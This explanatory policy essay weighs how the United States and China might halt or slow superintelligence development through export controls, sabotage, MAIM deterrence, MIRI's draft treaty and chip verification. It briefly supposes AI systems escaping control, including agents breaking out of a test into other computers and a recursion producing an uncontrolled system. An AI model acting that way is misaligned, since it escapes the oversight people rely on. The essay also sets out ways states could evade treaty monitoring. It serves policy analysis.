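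The result also depends on the assumption of even odds. If the United States had an 80 per cent chance of winning, it would need to be about 52 per cent sure that China would also halt before halting at a *p* of 20 per cent, while China would need to be only about 21 per cent sure of the United States. Below a *p* of about 6 per cent, the United States would prefer a race to a mutual halt even if it trusted China completely. On these numbers, the leading country is harder to persuade, and a longer American lead would make a mutual halt less attractive to the United States.

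## Could a state stop a rival's programme without its consent?

A government that fears a rival's superintelligence programme, and does not trust the rival to stop it, could try to slow it by refusing to sell the rival chips, breaking into its computers or bombing its data centres. Any of these would probably delay the programme, though the length of the delay would depend largely on how the rival responded.

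### Export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Chinese companies can still train models, but with fewer or slower chips, so their training runs take longer or have to be smaller. They also can't run as many copies of a finished model.

Supporters say the controls have worked. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them, calls them "incredibly successful" and says Chinese laboratories have stayed close only through talent, loopholes and distillation. *China's own Mythos is coming*, a Financial Times opinion article, says they helped give the United States its current seven-month lead. Neither claim shows how big the lead would have been without the controls. American companies would probably have led anyway, since they started earlier and had more money.

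Lin Junyang estimates that American laboratories have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which is the clearest sign that the controls hurt. If the leading companies increase the computing power they put into their best models fourfold each year, a laboratory with a tenth as much should be about 20 months behind. Most estimates of the actual gap are under a year, and some are only two or three months. The comparison is rough, because laboratories also use their chips to serve customers, but Chinese developers seem to have made up for much of the shortage in other ways.

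Smuggling is one way around the chip export controls. The Financial Times article cites a single case in which smugglers diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to China through south-east Asia. Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in other countries, which gives them the computing power without the chips entering China. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on this remote access on 16 November, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It is too early to tell how well the rule works. A ban on chip sales does little to prevent distillation, which needs only access to an American model.

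Washington has also chosen to allow some sales of AI chips to China. The Financial Times article calls for ending all such sales, including those of older chips such as Nvidia's H200, whereas the White House thinks they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Both sides worry that China will eventually make good chips of its own. A tighter embargo would slow Chinese laboratories now but give Chinese chipmakers more customers. Beijing could also retaliate by withholding rare earths, which many Western industries need.

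Export controls are the least dangerous way to slow a rival, and they have probably delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years. But they only reduce a country's total supply of chips, so if Beijing made superintelligence a priority, it could move chips from shopping apps and chatbots to one project.

### Cyber sabotage

An attacker who got into an AI company's network could delete its models, switch off the cooling, or alter the training code so that a model learned badly. The crudest attacks are the easiest to recover from. Engineers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a crash might set them back a few hours or days. Corruption that goes unnoticed is worse, because engineers who discovered it after six weeks would lose six weeks of work and might not know which earlier copies to trust.

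The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel are widely believed to have written. Around 2009 and 2010, it wrecked about 1,000 of the centrifuges Iran was using to enrich uranium at Natanz. Iran replaced them and carried on, and analysts still disagree about whether the attack delayed the programme by a year or more or barely slowed it.

After being hacked, an AI company could fix the flaw that let the attacker in, disconnect its most important computers from the internet and vet its staff more carefully. A discovered flaw seldom works twice, so a state that relied on sabotage would need a steady supply of new ones. The extra security would also slow the company down, perhaps by more than the attack did.

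Jacob Stokes of CNAS, quoted in TechRadar, writes that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". If he is right, a government could use them without risking a war, but the attacks would then do little to deter a rival that badly wanted superintelligence.

### Strikes on data centres

Big data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Stopping a large country's AI development would take far more than strikes like these, because the country would keep receiving new chips.

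Suppose a country has 100,000 advanced chips and is tripling its stock every year, so it expects to have 300,000 a year from now. An attack destroys 90,000 of them, but deliveries continue as planned. A year later the country has 210,000 chips, a number it would otherwise have reached after about eight months. Losing nine-tenths of its chips has therefore set it back by about four months. If the attack also halved deliveries, the country would have 110,000 chips after a year, a setback of about 11 months.

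The government could also take over the chips that survived. Suppose the leading laboratory was using 25,000 of the country's 100,000 chips, and the attack destroyed half the total. If the government gave the laboratory 90 per cent of what was left, the laboratory would have 45,000 chips, nearly twice as many as before the attack.

These figures are only illustrative. More detailed modelling, which includes attacks on chip factories and repeated strikes on new data centres, suggests a delay of roughly one to five years, or at most three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence. Even this delay would require hitting several dozen sites, many of them on the territory of a nuclear power. The task would be harder for China, which would have more American sites to destroy and fewer forces able to reach them.

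Timing is another difficulty. An early attack on chip factories would do the most damage, since most of the chips a superintelligence project needs do not exist yet. But a government would then have little evidence that the project was dangerous, and few leaders would risk a war over a forecast. By the time the evidence was good, the rival would have installed most of its chips.

Stokes has done more than anyone else to bring this subject into public debate. His report for CNAS, published on 27 August 2026, recommends an exercise to work out when and how the United States might act against a Chinese AGI project, and preparations to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other parts of the government should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme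 measures. He said that policymakers in the past learned how nuclear weapons worked and would then "work backwards from the science to the policy implications".

In those remarks Stokes asked only for preparation. In the report he goes further, saying that Washington should consider strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before it is finished. Agencies would have to decide which sites to hit and with what, and weigh the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog in Washington, replied that striking data centres over what they might do would be "the height of recklessness". Stokes has left government, and no American official appears to have endorsed the idea.

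Both sides of such arguments often cite Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 7 June 1981, before it had started operating, and Iraq never rebuilt it. Defenders of the raid say that without it Saddam Hussein might have had a nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Other scholars think the raid made things worse. Osirak was poorly suited to producing plutonium for bombs, and Iraq would have had to produce it while French technicians and international inspectors were watching. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq was only drifting towards a weapons programme before the raid and committed itself to one afterwards. Saddam put far more people and money into the effort and switched to enriching uranium in secret. Foreign intelligence services missed most of this, and inspectors uncovered the full programme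 only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

Both accounts could be partly true. The raid probably closed one route to a bomb and pushed Iraq on to another that was harder to detect. Strikes on Chinese data centres could have a similar effect, by turning commercial projects that publish their models into a military one that does not. Such strikes would also be much riskier than the raid on Osirak, because China, unlike Iraq, could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Iraq needed a foreign supplier to replace its reactor, whereas China has its own engineers, chip industry and copies of its models to rebuild with.

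### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists hope that the threat of sabotage alone would deter rivals. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power holds back from attacking because it expects devastating retaliation. Under MAIM, a state refrains from seeking sole control of a superintelligence because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt.

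Under MAIM, a state sabotages a rival's project before it produces superintelligence, whereas MAD relies on punishment after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this sabotage to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They point out that MAIM can work even if the victim never learns who was responsible, because the project is ruined either way.

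This holds only if each side can see what the other is doing. The event that matters most is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors without human help. They fear that it could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or produce a system that nobody controls, so even an ally of the country that started it would have reason to object.

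Each side must also threaten action that would harm the other. The proposed steps escalate from covert interference with training runs to open cyberattacks, and then to the physical destruction of data centres. The milder steps serve partly as warnings.

Finally, each side has to believe that the other is able and willing to escalate in response to a bid for superintelligence, and that it will not escalate without one. The second belief matters because a government that expects to be attacked whatever it does gains nothing by holding back.

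*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes between MAIM as a prediction and as a recommendation. The prediction is that the United States will not build superintelligence alone, because rivals would threaten or sabotage the project. The recommendation is that the United States and China should increase their capabilities together, slowly and safely, with the threat of sabotage still in place. Neither is a permanent halt, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to hold off a dangerous bid for superintelligence for some years, until countries can agree on something more stable.

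### Would the threat work?

In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a country from pursuing its programme, because the country would lose the programme whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged.

Suppose victory is worth +10, as in the earlier game, and a bid for superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of surviving sabotage. Leaving aside loss of control, a bid is worth +2 on average if failure does no harm beyond the lost project, while holding back is worth 0. The threat of sabotage therefore deters a bid only if failure would harm the country by more than 2.5 on the same scale.

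Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that failed would lose more than the project. It would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, leaving less for research, and ignoring repeated warnings would show everyone that its intentions were hostile. They add that MAIM could be useful even if it did not prevent superintelligence, because threats against an intelligence recursion in particular might steer a country towards safer methods. This answer is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal, since most people expect much more from deterrence than a slower and somewhat safer race.

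In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of the three RAND authors writes that MAIM's threat "just isn't credible", because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is fragile because most laboratories have lax security, the biggest data centres are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They are probably right that a state could do a lot of damage, but MAIM needs a threat that is both believable and severe. Such a threat is hard to find, because the attacks a government would readily carry out, such as hacking, cause short delays, and those that cause long delays could start a nuclear war.

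AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that governments might miss real progress until it is too late, or mistake normal work for a bid for dominance and attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause a war, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that the fear would exist either way, but a policy of sabotage would make a false alarm more dangerous if it meant that agencies had attacks ready to launch.

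Other critics say that MAIM has no clear red lines. David Abecassis argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if progress were faster. They also say red lines need not be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested exactly where that line is.

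The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice if the American power grid went down, whereas automated research is more likely to arrive gradually. It is hard to say when a system like OpenAI's "research intern" would count as fully autonomous, and a rival would have to judge this from outside, probably using stolen documents.

Even if the lines were clear, a country could respond by spreading its chips across many smaller sites, protecting them better or hiding them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Fear of an attack might also persuade a government to finish quickly, before its rivals were ready. Hendrycks and Khoja think the cost of protection would slow such an effort, and under MAIM, countries are meant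 to avoid protecting their projects in ways that others might see as a drastic escalation.

That request goes against most military instincts, and against another RAND proposal. Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy depends on a more resilient AI industry, so that an attack would achieve less. During the Cold War, nuclear powers protected their missiles so that neither side could win by striking first, but left their cities exposed. Frelinger and Mueller want data centres to be protected more like the missiles, whereas under MAIM they would be left exposed, more like the cities. If governments expect rivals to build superintelligence regardless, they will probably prefer resilience, since leaving their own projects exposed would mean relying on the restraint of the rivals they were threatening.

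Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* examines the assumptions behind MAIM, beginning with the claim that superintelligence leads to world domination. He and Oscar Delaney say the United States and China are probably only months apart, and question whether either could gain a decisive advantage. They also doubt that governments would have the foresight to act in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the first point that a recursion could stretch a lead of months into an unbeatable one, which nobody can yet confirm or rule out. They reply to the second that it is already the job of spies and military hackers to get into rivals' systems, and that they need little excuse to do it. That is plausible for espionage, but in September 2026 Stokes was still urging American agencies to start assessing their intelligence needs, which suggests that planning for anything more drastic may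 not have got far.

The two sides also disagree about who the aggressor would be. Rehman and colleagues describe threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that description better fits a bid for total dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect most governments to agree once the stakes are clear to them. Early signs suggest that China is unlikely to. In its response to Stokes, the state-run Global Times warned that the world's digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could be labelled a "strategic threat". It did not discuss whether China might want to stop an American project in the same way, although China has more reason to because it is behind.

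Hendrycks and Khoja say that a minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, because states can already spy on and sabotage each other. But they admit that the more stable versions include verification, enforcement and regular talks about red lines, and that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt only if they could detect and stop cheating. A state can therefore delay a rival without its consent, but even the leading advocates of sabotage think a lasting delay would require the rival's cooperation.

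## What would an international halt or limit require?

If a lasting delay needs the rival's cooperation, two governments that distrust each other have to agree on what to stop. Their options range from a promise to report accidents to a ban on superintelligence, and the weaker agreements are easier to sign largely because they restrict less.

The most detailed plan for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles, each with a commentary. Scher and colleagues published a version without the appendices in conference proceedings in July 2026.

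### From accident reports to a ban

Under the weakest kind of agreement, each government would tell the other about serious incidents, such as AI agents breaking out of a test and into other people's computers. A warning could keep a government from mistaking a runaway system for an attack, but the agreement would not prevent the accident or limit what companies build. Scher and colleagues would start at about this level, with hotlines and a joint promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. Later, each country would notify the other of its largest training runs and send it a confidential yearly report on its most consequential systems.

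Shared testing standards would do more, provided both governments kept failing models off the market. They could agree, for example, on how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. But a model has to exist before anyone can test it, so a company could still build a dangerous one and use it privately, or lose it to thieves. Tests also find only the dangers their designers thought to look for.

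A limit on pace would let companies keep building better models, but more slowly. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, says that a 2026 letter called for preparations to slow down if necessary, and that people have since argued about when slowing down would be prudent.

Limiting the growth of training compute would slow AI progress only partly, because training methods would keep improving. Suppose companies would otherwise increase their training compute fourfold each year, but governments only let them double it. By an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. Effective compute, which accounts for both hardware and methods, would then grow sixfold a year instead of twelvefold, and a thousandfold increase would take about 3.9 years instead of 2.8. Even if governments froze training compute, better methods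 alone would produce the same increase in a little over six years.

A cap on training compute is a freeze of this kind, and it would prevent the largest training runs. But if the cap stayed at 10^24 operations while methods kept improving, in about four years a legal run would produce a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

A ban on superintelligence prohibits the outcome people fear, but like the American pause bills, it also needs a measurable limit, such as a cap. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and they presume that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build it. In the conference version of their paper, they present their agreement as one way to implement the prohibition that Mullen and Beall signed.

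Kreps and colleagues think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI and propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. That separation might restrain armies, but it would do little to stop anyone from building a general model, because the same model can serve both uses.

### How the MIRI agreement would work

In Article I, each member promises not to build superintelligence or let anyone in its territory build it. Members must also help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from building it.

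Under Article III, the United States and China would at first be the only members of the agreement's Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would maintain the detailed rules, subject to a veto by either country. In an emergency its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

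Articles II and IV limit training by the number of operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Developers need no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developers submit their code, data and estimated total; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving vehicles and medicine |
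| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

The cap of 10^24 operations is low. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the cap by mid-2025. A model with 20 billion parameters, trained on 8 trillion fragments of text, would fall just under it. The American pause bills would set their threshold ten times higher. Scher and colleagues, who describe their numbers as guesses, chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous and better methods will achieve more with each operation.

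Enforcing these limits would require knowing where the chips are. The unit of computing power is the H100, named after an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. Under Article V, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a declared and monitored site. Each country would have 120 days to find these clusters, gather them and submit a register of their locations, types and quantities. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands, but owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

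The 120 days look optimistic even by the paper's own timetable, which puts clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the register on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year.

Under Article VI, inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. This is feasible because production depends on a few companies. TSMC of Taiwan has about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. The council could also cap yearly production so that no country could build up a stockpile and then withdraw. If inspectors could not tell whether a group of chips was being used for forbidden work, Article VII would require the owner to switch them off.

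People could keep using existing AI models on monitored chips, and models whose parameters are already public would stay public, since nobody can recall them. The limit on further training is meant to stop developers from turning these models into much stronger ones. Hegseth's demand that the Pentagon get the newest commercial models within 30 days of release would then serve little purpose.

Article VII would hold military data centres to the same limits as other data centres but allow lighter checks at sites that matter for national security, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. Armed forces would be unlikely to accept stricter checks, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at a military site. Scher and colleagues concede that rivals might be unable to detect secret work inside military facilities, and that unequal checks could look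 unfair.

The agreement has no end date. The proposal leaves the conditions for lifting the halt open to debate, but suggests waiting until alignment research has had years of success, there is a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation are in place. A single project under global monitoring could then proceed cautiously. The proposal says all this could take decades. Because the council needs consensus, either Washington or Beijing could keep the halt in place after the other had decided it was safe to lift it.

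Leaving early would be difficult by design. Under Article XV, a country would give 12 months' notice and spend that year surrendering its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or making them unusable. If it tried to build superintelligence after leaving, the other countries could still act against it. The United States seems very unlikely to give up its data centres to leave an agreement it no longer believed in. The paper acknowledges that barriers to withdrawal are a challenge in practice and mentions stronger ones, such as switches that would let each superpower permanently disable the other's clusters.

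### What sixteen chips can do

Anyone can check whether the chip limit and the training limits fit together:

FLOP = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Sixteen chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent for a year, give

16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 2 × 10^23

A year's work on the largest cluster that nobody has to declare therefore comes to a fifth of the 10^24 cap. On the same assumptions, bigger clusters are much faster:

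| Chips | 10^22 (monitoring starts) | 10^23 (limit on further training) | 10^24 (ban) | 10^26 (100 times the ban) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues assume that developers would use a less precise number format, which roughly doubles the speed, and achieve 50 per cent utilisation. Sixteen chips would then reach 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in two years. Even at that speed, a small undeclared cluster would be a poor way to break the main ban.

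The limit on further training would be much easier to break. Someone who downloaded a powerful public model could pass 10^23 operations on sixteen undeclared chips in six months, or in about ten weeks on the paper's assumptions. The run would be illegal, but the register of chips would not reveal it.

Cheats could also combine clusters. Five groups of sixteen chips would together reach 10^24 operations in a year. The proposal would therefore count chips working on the same job as one cluster, wherever they are, and restrict research into training models across scattered sites.

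The last row of the table shows a different weakness. A government that seized a monitored data centre with 100,000 chips and expelled the inspectors could complete a training run a hundred times over the limit in a month. Other governments would know, but would have only that month to respond. If members destroyed their chips and chip factories instead, a breakout might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they are optimistic about monitoring and because people would lose the benefits of existing AI.

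### A treaty with more voters

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published a similar draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say in it that they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law. Their draft uses the same limits on training and chips, but would create an International Superintelligence Agency in which every member has a vote.

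| | MIRI agreement | Yudkowsky and Soares's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China at first | 15 countries, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Short-notice inspection of a suspicious site | The whole council must agree | A majority is enough |
| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Inspectors from both superpowers must approve | Silence from the agency for 30 days counts as approval |
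| Details of declared runs | The United States and China receive them | The agency keeps them unless it finds a violation |
| Research into AI beyond machine learning | Restricted if it would materially advance towards superintelligence | Restricted in general |

The voting rules matter most when one country suspects another. Under the MIRI agreement, if the United States asked to inspect a suspicious site in China, China could block the inspection by withholding its vote in the council. It could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement, and the United States could do the same. The majority rule removes this problem, but it would let eight other countries send inspectors into an American laboratory over American objections, and neither superpower seems likely to accept being overruled in this way.

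Scher and colleagues rely less on the council than this suggests. They expect each superpower to judge the other's compliance using its own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to share everything it learned with both. Each superpower would therefore decide for itself whether the other was cheating and how to respond.

### Countries that stay outside

By one estimate, if the United States alone halted development, a Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China stopped too but nobody restrained the rest of the world, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A lasting halt would therefore require both a treaty between the two superpowers and limits on developers elsewhere.

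In a reply to this objection, MIRI admits that countries outside the agreement could do harm even if none of them built a superintelligence. Members would have to pay to monitor them. Researchers might move to countries without restrictions, companies there could undercut firms that obey the rules, and a member might secretly move its forbidden research abroad.

MIRI would mainly deal with countries that stay out by denying them chips. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, it argues, no other country could make advanced AI chips, and any that outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also refuse to sell outsiders chipmaking equipment and could ban imports of their AI services. Members could use the coalition's supervised computers, and poorer ones would get technical help and money toward the costs. Researchers who moved abroad to do banned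 work would risk arrest.

This would probably work against a country starting from nothing, but it would be less effective against one that already had data centres or good smugglers. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. An outsider with only 10,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in less than ten months. Intelligence services could probably find a data centre of that size, but detection alone would not stop the run.

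### The threat of force

Under Article XII, members would next turn to sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed or there was no time for them, any member with credible evidence of a superintelligence project could sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, stop once the danger had passed, and take no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate or treat the attack as aggression.

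Critics can fairly call this a plan for war. Scher and colleagues reply that frightened governments would use force anyway, and that written rules would make the threat clearer and harder to abuse. They cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But they say precedents show only that governments can act this way, not that such action works. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its bomb despite sanctions.

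The legal case is weak because it relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. A country outside the agreement would also not have promised to forgo retaliation. The council is supposed to review each attack, but the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves. Between those two countries, the threat of force would be no more credible than under MAIM.

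MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) defends the plan by comparing it to a wartime alliance rather than to arms control. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Germany, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. MIRI argues that rivals cooperate at enormous cost when the threat is bad enough. At its peak, the Second World War took more than 40 per cent of America's yearly output. MIRI also thinks some powerful people want superintelligence too much to be deterred, so the coalition would have to make building it impossible.

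The comparison explains why enemies might sign such an agreement, but not why they would sign it in time. Stalin had a pact with Hitler until Germany invaded, and a superintelligence that attacked first might leave nobody to form an alliance. MIRI concedes that the danger may not look clear, external or defeatable, but expects it to become clearer. The alliances it lists also lasted only two to ten years, whereas the halt might have to last for decades. China's Nationalists and Communists were fighting each other again by 1941, while the Japanese were still in the country.

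### Banning research

Article VIII would restrict research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on better AI chips and new ways to make them, partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. The technical body would decide which of this research to ban and which only to monitor. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

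Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that the limits on chips would fail without it. If methods kept improving threefold a year, then after three years sixteen H100 chips could do in a year what takes more than 5 × 10^24 operations today, more than DeepSeek-V3 needed. In another year or two, an ordinary home computer could do what sixteen H100s can do now, and governments would have to monitor people's homes. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute about sevenfold by itself. One of the alternatives that BIGAI and other Chinese institutes are studying could bring a similar reduction.

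This is a good argument that a lasting cap requires restrictions on research, but it does not show that they would work, since one person with a whiteboard can come up with a new idea. The authors think enforcement is possible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, and a much smaller group is critical. Under Article IX, inspectors could interview researchers and work inside high-risk organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and some of them could presumably learn to do what those 5,000 do.

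American law has precedents for secrecy of this kind. Since 1946 it has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even outside government. It is still unclear whether this is constitutional, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against a magazine that wanted to explain the hydrogen bomb. Another cited precedent, the export rules that classed encryption as a weapon until 1996, is awkward because strong encryption spread around the world anyway.

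Some critics think enforcing a halt would be more dangerous than the research itself. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay from an earlier debate, argues that enforcing a ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse the power to track researchers and control chips. But they say the present course is worse, because it could give one to ten people control of an obedient superintelligence. That argument assumes someone could make a superintelligence obey, which MIRI doubts. MIRI's stronger reply is that even a harsh government is better than extinction, but this will persuade only people who already think extinction is likely.

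### Political will

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist. In mid-2025 they judged that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough. They also say that under the agreement people would lose the benefits of better AI, investors would lose money, inspectors might learn secrets, and the United States would give up its lead. MIRI replies in its May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement that political will often appears suddenly, perhaps after a disaster or a near miss. In the meantime, it wants governments to take the smaller steps, from hotlines to joint trials of monitoring equipment.

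The authors also argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to persuade governments. It might persuade them to want a mutual halt, but they would still have to trust each other to observe it. In the earlier game, where loss of control scored −100, a government facing a 10 per cent risk of losing control had to be 90 per cent sure that its rival would stop. If the government took extinction seriously enough to score loss of control at −1,000, it would need to be only 9 per cent sure.

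Waiting for a crisis could make the agreement harder to verify. The agreement mostly controls training and lets people run existing models fairly freely. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought this was acceptable because no existing model seemed able to advance superintelligence much just by running. OpenAI has since claimed to have an automated "research intern". If such systems become good enough to do the forbidden research themselves, inspectors would have to check what people ask their models to do, as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues expect that to be much harder, and perhaps impossible.

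## Could governments verify that a rival had stopped?

If a rival agreed to switch off its largest known data centres, governments could verify the shutdown with inspectors and existing equipment. It would be much harder to verify that chips left running were doing only permitted work, and harder still to verify that the rival had no hidden sites.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes a system in which each government reports its large groups of chips and what they are doing, and other governments check that the reports are accurate and complete. They could use six largely independent methods: security features inside the chips, taps on the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power draw, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think states could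 eventually verify rules on projects that use thousands of chips for months, but for now they expect a determined state to get around the technical methods.

A government that wants to cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to get caught, so strong checks on declared sites are of little use if hidden sites are easy to build. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals and finds that they focus more on monitoring known sites than on finding unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail.

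### Chip records and location checks

Factory records are a good starting point for verification because few companies make advanced chips or their parts. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, for example, produce the high-bandwidth memory that frontier chips need. MIRI's draft agreement would require inspectors to follow new chips from the factory, so they could notice when a batch went missing. The companies already keep production and sales records, but international tracking is only a proposal.

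Records of chips already sold have large gaps, which smuggling makes worse. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain untraced, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered only 15 per cent of the chips.

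A trusted server could help show where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. That would distinguish Singapore from Beijing but not identify a building. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out that this check also misses chips that smugglers divert between export and installation.

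The server must identify the chip that is replying, since a smuggler could leave a decoy behind. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recording each chip's tiny manufacturing differences before sale and comparing them with its later replies. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on exported American chips. Nvidia already offers voluntary monitoring, but *5G CATS* (2026) notes that this monitoring only reports whether a chip is inside the authorised region, so someone else has to act on the report. A country that makes its own chips could leave such features out.

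### Satellites and power records

Satellites can find large data centres without the owner's permission. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, and follows construction through a series of images. These signs become less distinctive as sites get smaller, as Koopmanschap and Barten's figures show:

| Chips (in H100s) | Power | Cooling equipment | Appearance from above |
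|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers | Unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A few ordinary air-conditioning units | A 12-metre shipping container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can still find most sites of 10,000 chips if nobody is trying to hide them. That figure comes from one small study, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may well do better. But a government could disguise a site or put it underground, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

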